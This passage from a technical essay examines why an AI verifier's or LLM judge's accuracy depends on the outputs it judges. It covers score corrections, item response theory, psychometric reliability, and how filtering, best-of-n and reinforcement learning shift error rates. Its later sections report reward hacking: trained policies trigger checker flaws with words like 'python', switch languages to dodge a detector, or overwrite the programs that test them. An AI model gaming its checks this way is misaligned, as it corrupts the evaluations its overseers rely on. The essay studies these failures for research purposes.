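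Verifying model outputs appears to meet both of Webb and Ting's conditions. Wrong outputs include surface errors and coherent errors, in proportions that differ between generators. Changing a solution's steps can also change whether it is correct.

### Correcting a score with fixed error rates

If a verifier's two error rates stayed fixed, developers could measure them once and use them to correct its results on any later set of outputs. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

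Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. The verifier accepts a share p of all outputs, made up of correct outputs that it rightly accepts and wrong ones that it wrongly accepts:

$$p = \theta(1-b) + (1-\theta)\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-b}$$

Lee and colleagues use as their running example a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect outputs (a) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b). If half of a generator's outputs are correct, this judge accepts 45% + 15% = 60% of them. The correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 50%, which is the true share. Without the correction, the judge's acceptance rate is too high for any generator whose true share is below 75% and too low for any above it.

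Both a and b are estimated from outputs with human labels, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies their sampling error. With 200 labeled outputs, half correct and half wrong, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Having raters label 200 of the generator's outputs, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 7 points. By Lee and colleagues' analysis, if half the outputs are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones, its accuracy has to be above about 85% for it to be worth using. They estimated the error rates of current judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found none accurate enough to beat direct human labeling.

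For judges like these, the correction saves labels only if one labeled set can serve several generators. Lee and colleagues show that it can, assuming the judge accepts correct outputs at the same rate in the labeled set as in the set being evaluated, and wrong outputs at the same rate in both. The share of correct outputs may differ between the sets. The proof is short because the formula uses only a and b from the labeled set.

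Other corrections lack this advantage. Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, adds the average gap between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labeled set to the judge's score on the new set. Suppose only 25% of the labeled outputs are correct. The judge in the example accepts 45% of them, a gap of −20 points, so this method would lower the judge's score for the new generator from 60% to 40%. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 50%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues compared five estimators while varying the share of correct outputs in the labeled set from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

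Lee and colleagues kept the judge's two error rates constant in their simulations, on the grounds that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets. That keeps the error function the same, but the two rates can still change with the kinds of mistakes a generator makes. Suppose a developer measured Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate as 32% on one generator, assumed that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, and applied the correction to the generator on which the false acceptance rate was 83%. If half of that generator's answers were correct, the judge would accept 86.5% of all its answers, and the correction would raise this score to 94%, even further from the true 50%.

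Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a failure of this kind in real data. Two generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct both generators' scores on the rest. These are the results for biology.

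| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Score corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |

The correction made the comparison worse, and every value in the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −49.3 to −19.4, has the wrong sign. This happened mainly because the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and the formula counted the extra rejections as mistakes by Gemma. It then divided by 1 − a − b, which was only 0.38 for Qwen's answers, and this multiplied the error by about 2.6. Even Qwen's own corrected score is 14 points too low.

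The judge's instructions may explain some of the difference in rates between the generators. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked the judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A correct answer with thin reasoning could then count as a false rejection, so a generator that explained less would look worse. Even so, it wouldn't be safe to apply one generator's rates to another.

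Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − a − b for each generator separately and checking whether the values agree, but this check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the two values were statistically compatible and the true difference between the generators was only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction gave −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. Using each generator's own error rates removes the need to assume that the values agree, but in biology it widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8. The judge accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers and 65.2% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts gave the correction almost no information to work with.

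As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate error rates for, say, short and long outputs, correcting each group, and combining the results. The rates then have to stay constant only within each group. However, whether a mistake is well hidden seems to matter more than the output's length, and it is much harder to measure.

### A latent ability

Designers of school tests face a similar problem, because a pupil who gets 90% on an easy test may get 50% on a hard one. Item response theory handles this by giving each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the difference between them affects the chance of a right answer. To use it for a verifier, let the verifier be the pupil and each output it judges be a question:

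$$P(\text{right verdict on output } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}\,-\,\text{difficulty}_i)}}$$

A verifier with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on outputs of difficulty 0, 50% on outputs of difficulty 2, and 27% on outputs of difficulty 3. Its accuracy changes with the outputs but its ability doesn't, so ability passes the swap test if the model is true. Predicting the verifier's accuracy on new outputs still requires knowing how difficult they are.

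Wright (1991), in *Scores, Reliabilities and Assumptions*, lists what the Rasch model requires of data. For verifiers, this means that all outputs must differ along a single scale of difficulty, with the same order for every verifier. It must be possible to estimate a verifier's ability without depending on which outputs it judged, and an output's difficulty without depending on which verifiers judged it. Once ability and difficulty are known, a mistake on one output must not make a mistake on another more likely.

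The first requirement, that a single order of difficulty fits every judge, fails if one judge accepts nearly everything and another rejects nearly everything. Correct outputs are easy for the lenient judge and hard for the strict one, and the reverse is true of wrong outputs. Separate abilities for accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones would fix this case, but not the reversal that Singh and colleagues found, in which judges mostly did better on answers from the group of generators they were trained on.

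The third requirement is also doubtful, because a checker that doesn't recognize an equivalent notation will make the same mistake on every output that uses it.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses item response theory, but for judges that give ratings, such as 1 to 5. In its model, the latent quantity is the quality of each output. The judge, with a given prompt, has one parameter for how sharply its ratings respond to quality and a series of thresholds at which it moves from one rating to the next. These parameters describe the judge, but estimating them requires outputs that receive every rating. If a judge gave only 3, 4 and 5, the data don't show when it would give a 1 or 2. Choi and colleagues therefore warn that the fitted parameters may not apply to the missing ratings, and they compare judges by the estimates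 of output quality instead.

### The error function and guarantees for every output

The error function e passes the swap test by definition, because how often an output occurs has no effect on it. This holds as long as the verdict depends only on the prompt and output. If a judge compares two answers and its verdict depends on their order, the order has to count as part of the input. If a company updates the model behind a judge, the judge becomes a new verifier with a new error function.

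Developers can measure a judge's error function e on the outputs they have tested, or its average over groups of similar outputs. They can't write down the whole function, because that would require a reference label for every possible output, and with those labels they would not need the judge.

We can sometimes prove a limit on e without measuring it. If e is at most 1% for every wrong output, then the false acceptance rate is at most 1% in every collection, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. This guarantee passes the swap test because it covers every output that a swap could introduce. It is also much harder to obtain than a low average. For a rule-based checker, a single accepted wrong output raises the largest value of e to 100%, even if no generator has produced that output.

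Formal proof checkers come closest to offering such a guarantee. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or program writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a precise formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the kernel works as designed, it accepts a proof only if the statement follows, so its false acceptance rate is zero whether the proof was written by a mathematician, guessed by a model, or produced by a model trained for months on the kernel's verdicts.

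The guarantee covers only the proofs that the kernel accepts. The kernel also rejects proofs that a mathematician would consider correct but that skip a step or use the wrong syntax. How often that happens depends on who writes the proofs, so the false rejection rate is not a property of the kernel itself.

The guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what someone meant to ask. Suppose a translation mistake yields a statement about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any claim about all of them is true, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems and confirmed 398 of them with mechanical proofs. Some statements were empty in this way, which inflated scores, while others were impossible to prove, which lowered them.

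When a language model does the translating, the verifier as a whole includes both the translator and the kernel, and it no longer has the kernel's guarantee. Gupta and Joshi report that one system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them reaches a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. This precision is again an average over the answers in a test, and it could change with a different generator.

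### The same dispute about educational tests

Psychologists and education researchers have argued for decades about whether a measured quality belongs to a test or to the results of giving it to particular people. The quality in question is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{\text{variance of the observed scores}}$$

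Suppose a test's errors have a variance of 9, or a typical size of 3 points. Its reliability is 0.91 in a mixed group whose scores have a variance of 100, but 0.50 in a selected group of similar pupils whose scores have a variance of 18, even though the questions and the typical error are the same. ERP Info's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* describes two imaginary researchers who measure reaction times in exactly the same way. One lets conditions vary between participants, which spreads out the participants' results, and gets a correlation of 0.969 between odd and even trials. The other is more careful and gets 0.587.

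Thompson and Vacha-Haase concluded that reliability is a property of scores and that it is wrong to call a test reliable. Bademci (*"Testin Güvenirliği" veya "Test Güvenilirdir" Diye İfade Etmek Doğru Değildir*) traces this argument to the 1970s, when Rowley wrote that an instrument is neither reliable nor unreliable in itself. Bademci recommends saying instead that the scores from a test have a certain reliability.

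"Reliability induction" means taking a reliability coefficient from a test manual or someone else's sample and assuming that it holds for one's own. Parsons, Kruijt and Fox (2019) credit the term to Vacha-Haase and two co-authors. The practice is common. According to *Psychometrics Primer*, Vacha-Haase and Thompson examined reviews covering more than 13,000 studies and found that 55% of the studies didn't mention reliability at all, while about 16% only repeated values from other sources. A developer who takes a judge's accuracy from its release notes and applies it to the outputs of a new generator makes the same assumption.

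Sawilowsky objected in 2000, in a comment whose title contrasted psychometrics with "datametrics", and Thompson and Vacha-Haase replied in the same volume of the journal that psychometrics *is* datametrics. There is a reasonable case for still speaking of a test's reliability. A publisher who tries out a test on a large, representative sample of ten-year-olds learns more about how it works for ten-year-olds than a researcher who gives it to thirty pupils at one school. But the publisher's figure still describes the test and ten-year-olds together. It is useful because many people want to test ten-year-olds and because that population changes slowly. Verifiers have no population of outputs that is comparably stable and widely relevant.

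The Rasch school agrees that reliability depends on the sample but holds that the standard error of measurement at each score level belongs to the test. Wright calls reliabilities "bits of local history" and recommends using this standard error instead. Under the Rasch model, it depends only on the person's ability and the difficulties of the questions. A test of 25 equally difficult questions has a standard error of 0.40 for a person whose ability matches that difficulty, and 0.94 for a person 3 units above it, for whom the questions are too easy to be very informative. A different group of pupils would have a different average error, but the error at each level would stay the same.

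This reply depends on the Rasch model being true of the test. If it is, the reply resolves the dispute in the same way as the error function does for verifiers. The test itself has an error for each level of ability, and a single figure for the whole test comes only from averaging those errors over a group of people.

Choi and colleagues treat low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the capability to judge. Zhu criticized this inference, and Choi and colleagues' own results for seven judges show the problem. All seven had reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.93 when judging the relevance of summaries, but between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging the understandability of chat replies. It is unlikely that all seven can judge relevance but not understandability. A simpler explanation is that most of the replies were about equally understandable, and that the yes-or-no scale left little room to tell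 them apart.

### Two defenses of the ordinary way of speaking

One could accept all of this and still say that accuracy belongs to the verifier, as fragility belongs to a glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if dropped. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A verifier also has a fixed tendency to make certain mistakes, even if the outputs that would trigger them never occur.

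This is right, but the disposition is the whole function that gives an error rate for each output distribution. In the earlier example of routine and tricky outputs, that function was 0.02 + 0.58w, where w is the share of tricky outputs. The function belongs to the verifier, and the accuracy of 95.1% at w = 5% describes only one point on it, just as "breaks when dropped from one meter onto stone" is one fact about a glass.

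Two verifiers can sometimes be ranked without specifying the outputs they are measured on. If one verifier's error probability is no higher than the other's on every output, it is at least as accurate on every distribution. The converse also holds, because a distribution can consist of one output. So if the generally better verifier is more likely to err on even one output, the ranking depends on the distribution. For example, GPT-4o had slightly higher balanced accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B on the strongest generator's logic and science answers, but it would do worse on a set of only the wrong answers.

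The other defense is that everyone understands the distribution from context. People say that water boils at 100°C and leave out "at sea level", and a developer who calls a judge 90% accurate can likewise leave out "on the outputs we use it for". This shorthand works well when a team uses one judge to score the same generator on the same kind of prompts every week, because everyone knows which outputs the figure describes and a fresh sample would give nearly the same result.

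A single accuracy figure for a judge, such as 90%, stops being reliable when the outputs change. A developer who downloads a judge may not know which generators wrote the outputs in its test, and a company can replace the generator behind a product without telling the people who maintain the judge. Using the judge can also change the outputs. When a developer uses its verdicts to select outputs or train a policy, the resulting outputs differ from those on which the judge's accuracy was measured.

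## How selection and training change the outputs being judged

When developers use a verifier to select outputs or train a policy, the outputs it rates favorably become more common. The verifier is as likely as before to misjudge any given output, but its accuracy changes because accuracy is an average weighted by how often each output appears.

The density ratio of an output is how often it occurs after optimization divided by how often it occurred before. An output with a ratio of 4 has become four times as common, and one with a ratio of 0 has disappeared. The average ratio over the original outputs is always 1, because the shares add up to 100% both before and after. This means an output can become more common only if others become less common.

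### Keeping only the accepted outputs

The simplest procedure is a filter. A generator produces many outputs, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer keeps only the accepted ones, for example as training data. If the verifier accepts a share s of the outputs, each accepted output's share of the set grows by a factor of 1/s.

A rule-based checker that gives the right verdict on 90% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones is 90% accurate on raw outputs, whatever share of them is correct. If 200 of 1,000 raw outputs are correct, the checker accepts 180 of these and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. If only these 260 outputs are kept, the checker's accuracy on them is about 69%, because it is right about 180 of them.

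The table repeats this calculation for other generators. The middle three columns are shares of all raw outputs.

| Raw outputs that are correct | False acceptances | False rejections | Accepted outputs | Accuracy on accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 97% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 2% | 26% | 69% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 14% | 32% |

The filter removes every false rejection and keeps every false acceptance, so accuracy can rise or fall. For this checker, it rises if more than half of the raw outputs are correct and falls if fewer than half are.

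Filtering changes the two separate error rates even more. The checker accepted every wrong output that remains, so its false acceptance rate on the filtered set is 100%. Its false rejection rate is 0%, because no rejected outputs remain. Both values follow from the filtering and would be the same for a much better or worse checker.

A rule-based checker would give the same verdicts if run again, but a judge that samples its words might reject some of the accepted outputs on a second reading, and a different judge might reject more. However, judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote over several verdicts can even make the filter worse, when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct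 ones. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Drawing more outputs doesn't help beyond a certain point either. Suppose a developer draws N outputs to one problem and submits a randomly chosen accepted one. Iyengar gives the probability that this submission is correct as

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

where c is the share of raw outputs that are both correct and accepted. The part in parentheses is the chance that the checker accepts at least one output. For the generator that is correct 20% of the time, c is 18% and s is 26%. The submission is correct 18% of the time with one output and 66% with ten, but never more than 69%. Ten outputs include at least one correct answer 89% of the time, so the checker wastes many of them.

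The result also depends on whether the developer filters each problem separately, because filtering a pool of outputs changes the mix of problems as well as the mix of answers. Suppose half of the raw outputs answer an easy problem, with 80% correct, and the other half answer a hard one, with 5% correct. If the developer pools them, 84% of the accepted outputs answer the easy problem, and the checker is right on about 87% of all accepted outputs. If the developer instead keeps one accepted output for each problem, the checker is right on only 65% of them on average.

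### Choosing the best of n outputs

Best-of-n uses a verifier that returns scores, such as a reward model. The generator writes n outputs to the same prompt, the verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive how often each output wins. Let F(y) be the share of raw outputs that score no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. If no two different outputs have the same score, the probability of choosing y is

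$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

For y to be selected, none of the n outputs can score higher than y, and at least one must match its score. When each output is rare, as with long texts, the density ratio is approximately n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. It depends only on y's rank, not on how far its score exceeds the others.

| Output's score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher than 50% of raw outputs | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
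| higher than 90% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| higher than 99% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 37 |
| highest of all | 4 | 16 | 100 |

An output that beats 90% of the others becomes about three times as common at n = 4 or n = 16. At n = 100 it almost disappears, because at least one of the other 99 outputs nearly always scores higher.

Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as common. It can only choose an output that is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's chance of appearing in a single draw. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply the same limit.

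Best-of-n can turn a negligible flaw into a serious one by multiplying its frequency by a factor close to n. Suppose that one raw output in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest score. This flaw changes held-out accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. Best-of-n picks the flawed output whenever it appears among the n draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

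Increasing n may make the winner more likely to be correct at first, then less likely. Suppose that 20% of the raw outputs are correct and 0.1% have the flaw, and that the verifier ranks flawed outputs first, correct ones second and all others last. The winner is correct if the n draws include a correct output and no flawed one. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ, which is 20% at n = 1, 88% at n = 10 and 97% at its peak, around n = 24. It then falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000.

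*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this shape is typical for two methods of selecting outputs. As selection becomes stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Iyengar shows that with best-of-n, the share of correct choices approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores as n grows. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted outputs, and the verifier's average accuracy doesn't determine which.

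### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The policy starts as a copy of the original generator, and developers often add a penalty to keep it close to that starting point. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which for a single prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the original output distribution and π the policy's. The fraction is the density ratio, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of the original probability and doubles the rest has moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

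Researchers also use this measure for best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues show that its value is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, although many papers give this formula as the value itself. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, for example, the measure can never exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows indefinitely with n.

Training with the penalty tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. The policy that achieves the maximum is

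$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the original outputs. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the distribution in the formula. The policy has no effect on β log Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore the one in the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

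Here, how common an output becomes depends on the size of its reward advantage. Each β of advantage multiplies its frequency relative to another output's by e ≈ 2.7. Suppose all outputs have the same reward except the flawed one in 1,000, whose reward is higher. With an advantage of 7β, its weight is 0.001 × e⁷ ≈ 1.10, compared with 0.999 for everything else, so its share rises from 0.1% to about 52%. With an advantage of 3β, its share would be only 2%, and with 10β it would be 96%.

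If the verifier only accepts or rejects, with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all accepted outputs to a prompt by the same factor. For a prompt where the verifier initially accepts 26% of outputs, that share rises to 49% with β = 1, to 72% with β = 0.5 and to over 99.9% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the result approaches that of applying the filter to each prompt separately. The share of accepted outputs that are correct doesn't change, so it stays at 69% in the example.

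The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may produce a different one. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β tends to concentrate the policy on a few accepted outputs instead of spreading it over all of them, because a network can easily learn to reproduce one accepted text word by word. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If a policy settles on a single accepted answer to a prompt, the verifier is either right about every output for that prompt or wrong about every one.

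Training can also change the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones, even though the verifier rewards them all equally. All outputs depend on the same network parameters, so a step that makes one output more probable also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this for a verifier that accepts all correct outputs and some wrong ones, in an idealized form of training with continuous steps and no sampling noise. They show that the share q of wrong outputs among the accepted ones grows exactly when

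$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

G is the group of correct outputs, H the wrong but accepted ones, and N the rejected ones. For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The term with q is never negative, so it can only raise the share of wrong outputs, because these outputs also contribute to the reward. The product on the left is positive if a change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors wrong accepted outputs over correct ones. If the product is negative enough, the share of wrong outputs shrinks. All these quantities change with the policy, so the share may grow at one moment and not the next.

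A developer can't detect such a shift from the reward alone. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove that without information about correctness from another source, even a complete record of the training isn't enough to tell whether any accepted outputs are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct.

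### How the error rate changes

One identity covers all three procedures. Let D be the original output distribution, D′ the distribution after optimization, w = D′/D the density ratio, and e the verifier's error function. Then

$$\text{error rate after} = \sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,w(x,y)\,e(x,y) = \text{error rate before} + \mathrm{Cov}_D(w,e)$$

The first step replaces D′ with D times w. The second uses the fact that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since the average of w is 1, the product of the averages is the original error rate. The covariance is positive if the outputs on which the verifier tends to err have become more common, and negative if they have become rarer. If w and e are uncorrelated over the original outputs, the error rate stays the same, no matter how much the distribution has changed.

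In the example with 20% correct outputs, false acceptances make up 8% of the raw outputs, and filtering makes them 3.85 times as common. The error rate after filtering is 8% × 3.85 = 30.8%, so the covariance is +20.8 percentage points. With 80% correct outputs, the error rate after filtering is 2% × 1.35 = 2.7%, and the covariance is −7.3 points.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) trains reward models using the first step of this identity, known as importance weighting. An old comparison gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the old one to produce its outputs. The weight is the product of the two outputs' density ratios, so if both outputs have become three times as common, the comparison counts nine times as much.

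Optimizing outputs for a verifier's score tends to make false acceptances more common, because they score high, and false rejections less common, because they score low. If most of the original errors are false rejections, overall accuracy can improve even as false acceptances increase.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed an extreme case of false rejections falling during training. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and they deliberately added faults to an exact checker. One version of the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false rejection rate started near 100% but soon fell, even though its rules stayed the same, because the models changed how they answered. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive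 English words that kept the language detector from recognizing its text as English.

### Where new errors come from

The identity doesn't show whether a developer could have predicted a change from the original outputs or would have needed different outputs. Changes come from three sources, which require different tests.

One source is a change in how common existing errors are, as with the flawed output in 1,000. A test of 10,000 raw outputs would contain about ten of these, and a developer who knew the density ratios could estimate the new error rate without collecting new outputs. But the estimate can be very noisy. At n = 1,000, selection makes the flawed output 632 times as common. With a test of only 1,000 raw outputs, its estimated share after selection would be 0% if the test contained no flawed output, 63% if it contained one, and an impossible 126% if it contained two.

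Optimization can also produce outputs that the original generator practically never produced. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so the density ratio always exists. But no realistic test will include an output with a probability of one in a trillion. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 would raise that probability to at most one in a billion. Reinforcement learning can raise it much further, because it draws new outputs from the changed policy at every step, and the increases from many steps multiply.

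*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes such a case in a traffic simulation. The optimized policy stopped indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy reward had tracked the true reward well on ordinary driving, but stopping on the on-ramps earned a high proxy reward and a low true one. Even a larger sample of ordinary driving would have contained almost no examples of this behavior.

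Reward models are especially likely to fail on unfamiliar outputs, because developers fit them to the original generator's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited training data from that generator wouldn't solve the problem if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, because the best fit to the original outputs is generally not the best fit to the new ones. An ordinary held-out test also doesn't measure a reward model's accuracy in situations its agent has never visited. Earlier, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model needs to be accurate in such situations, both to steer the agent away from bad ones and to encourage it to explore good ones.

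The third source is the policy's own improvement, which can make its remaining mistakes harder to see. This could happen without any exploitation of the verifier, even if a perfect verifier supplied all the rewards and the developer used an imperfect one only to check the results. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% between two generators, neither of which had been optimized against it. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that false acceptance rates rise with a generator's capability. For verifiers that return scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to the acceptance threshold. This suggests that raising the threshold for stronger generators would remove at least some of these errors.

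Suppose training raises a policy's share of correct outputs from 50% to 80%, while the verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs throughout, its accuracy falls from 79% to 75%. The policy makes far fewer mistakes, but the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted hardly changes, from 16% to 17%. A developer could find out how much of a real decline in accuracy comes from the policy's improvement alone by testing the verifier on an equally capable generator that was not trained on the verifier's verdicts.

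### When training doesn't exploit a flaw

A policy cannot learn to exploit a verifier's errors, however much it is optimized, if they occur at random with a probability that depends only on whether the output is correct, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* assumes. With a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, a wrong output receives an average reward of 0.3 and a correct one receives 0.9. No kind of wrong output receives a higher average reward than any other, so the policy can raise its average reward only by being correct more often.

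In that case, the two error rates stay at 30% and 10% throughout training, and the verifier's overall accuracy improves as the policy solves more problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which the speed of learning depends on one minus the sum of the two error rates. Learning slows as this number approaches zero, and the policy gets worse if the number is negative. When Egashira and colleagues added random errors at rates of 20% and 50%, training took longer but mostly reached a similar final level of performance.

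Real verifiers rarely err this randomly, and some of their errors are exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tested this by making the checker accept any output that contained a particular word. With an accurate checker, the policy eventually solved 85.6% of the problems. Its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Both words earned the same reward, but they led to different behavior. After opening with "Certainly", the policy mostly wrote ordinary, correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something resembling computer code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's result.

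The researchers then tried many three-word phrases as triggers. A phrase's effect depended mainly on how often the original model used it and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases caused a collapse if they were associated with bad answers and usually led to a plateau if they were associated with good ones. Rare phrases associated with bad answers became even rarer and had no effect on training, although the checker would have accepted every answer that contained one.

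In the earlier example, the flawed output scored higher than every correct one. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can't give a flawed output that advantage, because a correct output also earns the full reward of 1. As the policy solves more problems, most of its outputs are accepted, so a flawed output gains little from being accepted. A rare flaw can therefore disappear if the policy learns to solve the problems before the flaw becomes common.

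A checker with a lower initial false acceptance rate can still lead to worse performance after training. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any number within a certain distance of the right answer, above or below, and performance reached a plateau. They then allowed errors in only one direction, so the checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and its initial false acceptance rate fell. Final performance was worse, especially for the OLMo model, probably because the rewards now consistently pushed the model's answers too far in that direction.

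A policy may also never encounter the trigger. In these experiments, the policy generated 256 outputs per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. At a constant rate of one in 1,000, a flawed output would appear about 128 times. At one in a million, it would have only a 12% chance of appearing at least once. Training could still raise that chance by first reinforcing similar outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built eight known biases into judges. The policy began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

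Errors that developers didn't plant can remain unexploited too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied an existing collection of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. They identified the affected tasks before training, then checked what the policy did with them. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Although the tests made the same errors every time, the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy didn't learn to trigger them more often.

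Such a result applies only to that policy and its training history. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could earn rewards by overwriting the program that tested their answers. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the trick, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

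## How far a held-out figure can be carried

Suppose a developer knows that a verifier misjudges 5% of a generator's ordinary outputs, but not which ones. If the prompts, the verifier and the reference labels stay the same, the developer can still prove an upper limit on the error rate after optimization, provided there is a known limit on how much more common any output can become. For example, if no output becomes more than twice as common, the error rate can't exceed 10%. The upper limit is useful after light optimization, but it soon rises to 100% as optimization continues.

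### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection makes any output at most n times as common, so the verifier's error rate after selection is at most n times the original rate. For a verifier that returns scores, an error here means a score on the wrong side of the acceptance threshold. An error rate of 5% can rise to at most 25% at n = 5 and 50% at n = 10. From n = 20 on, the bound is 100% or more, so it no longer limits the error rate.

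A lower limit follows from the fact that best-of-n can return a misjudged output only if it has drawn one. If the draws are independent and the original error rate is ε, the probability of drawing at least one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

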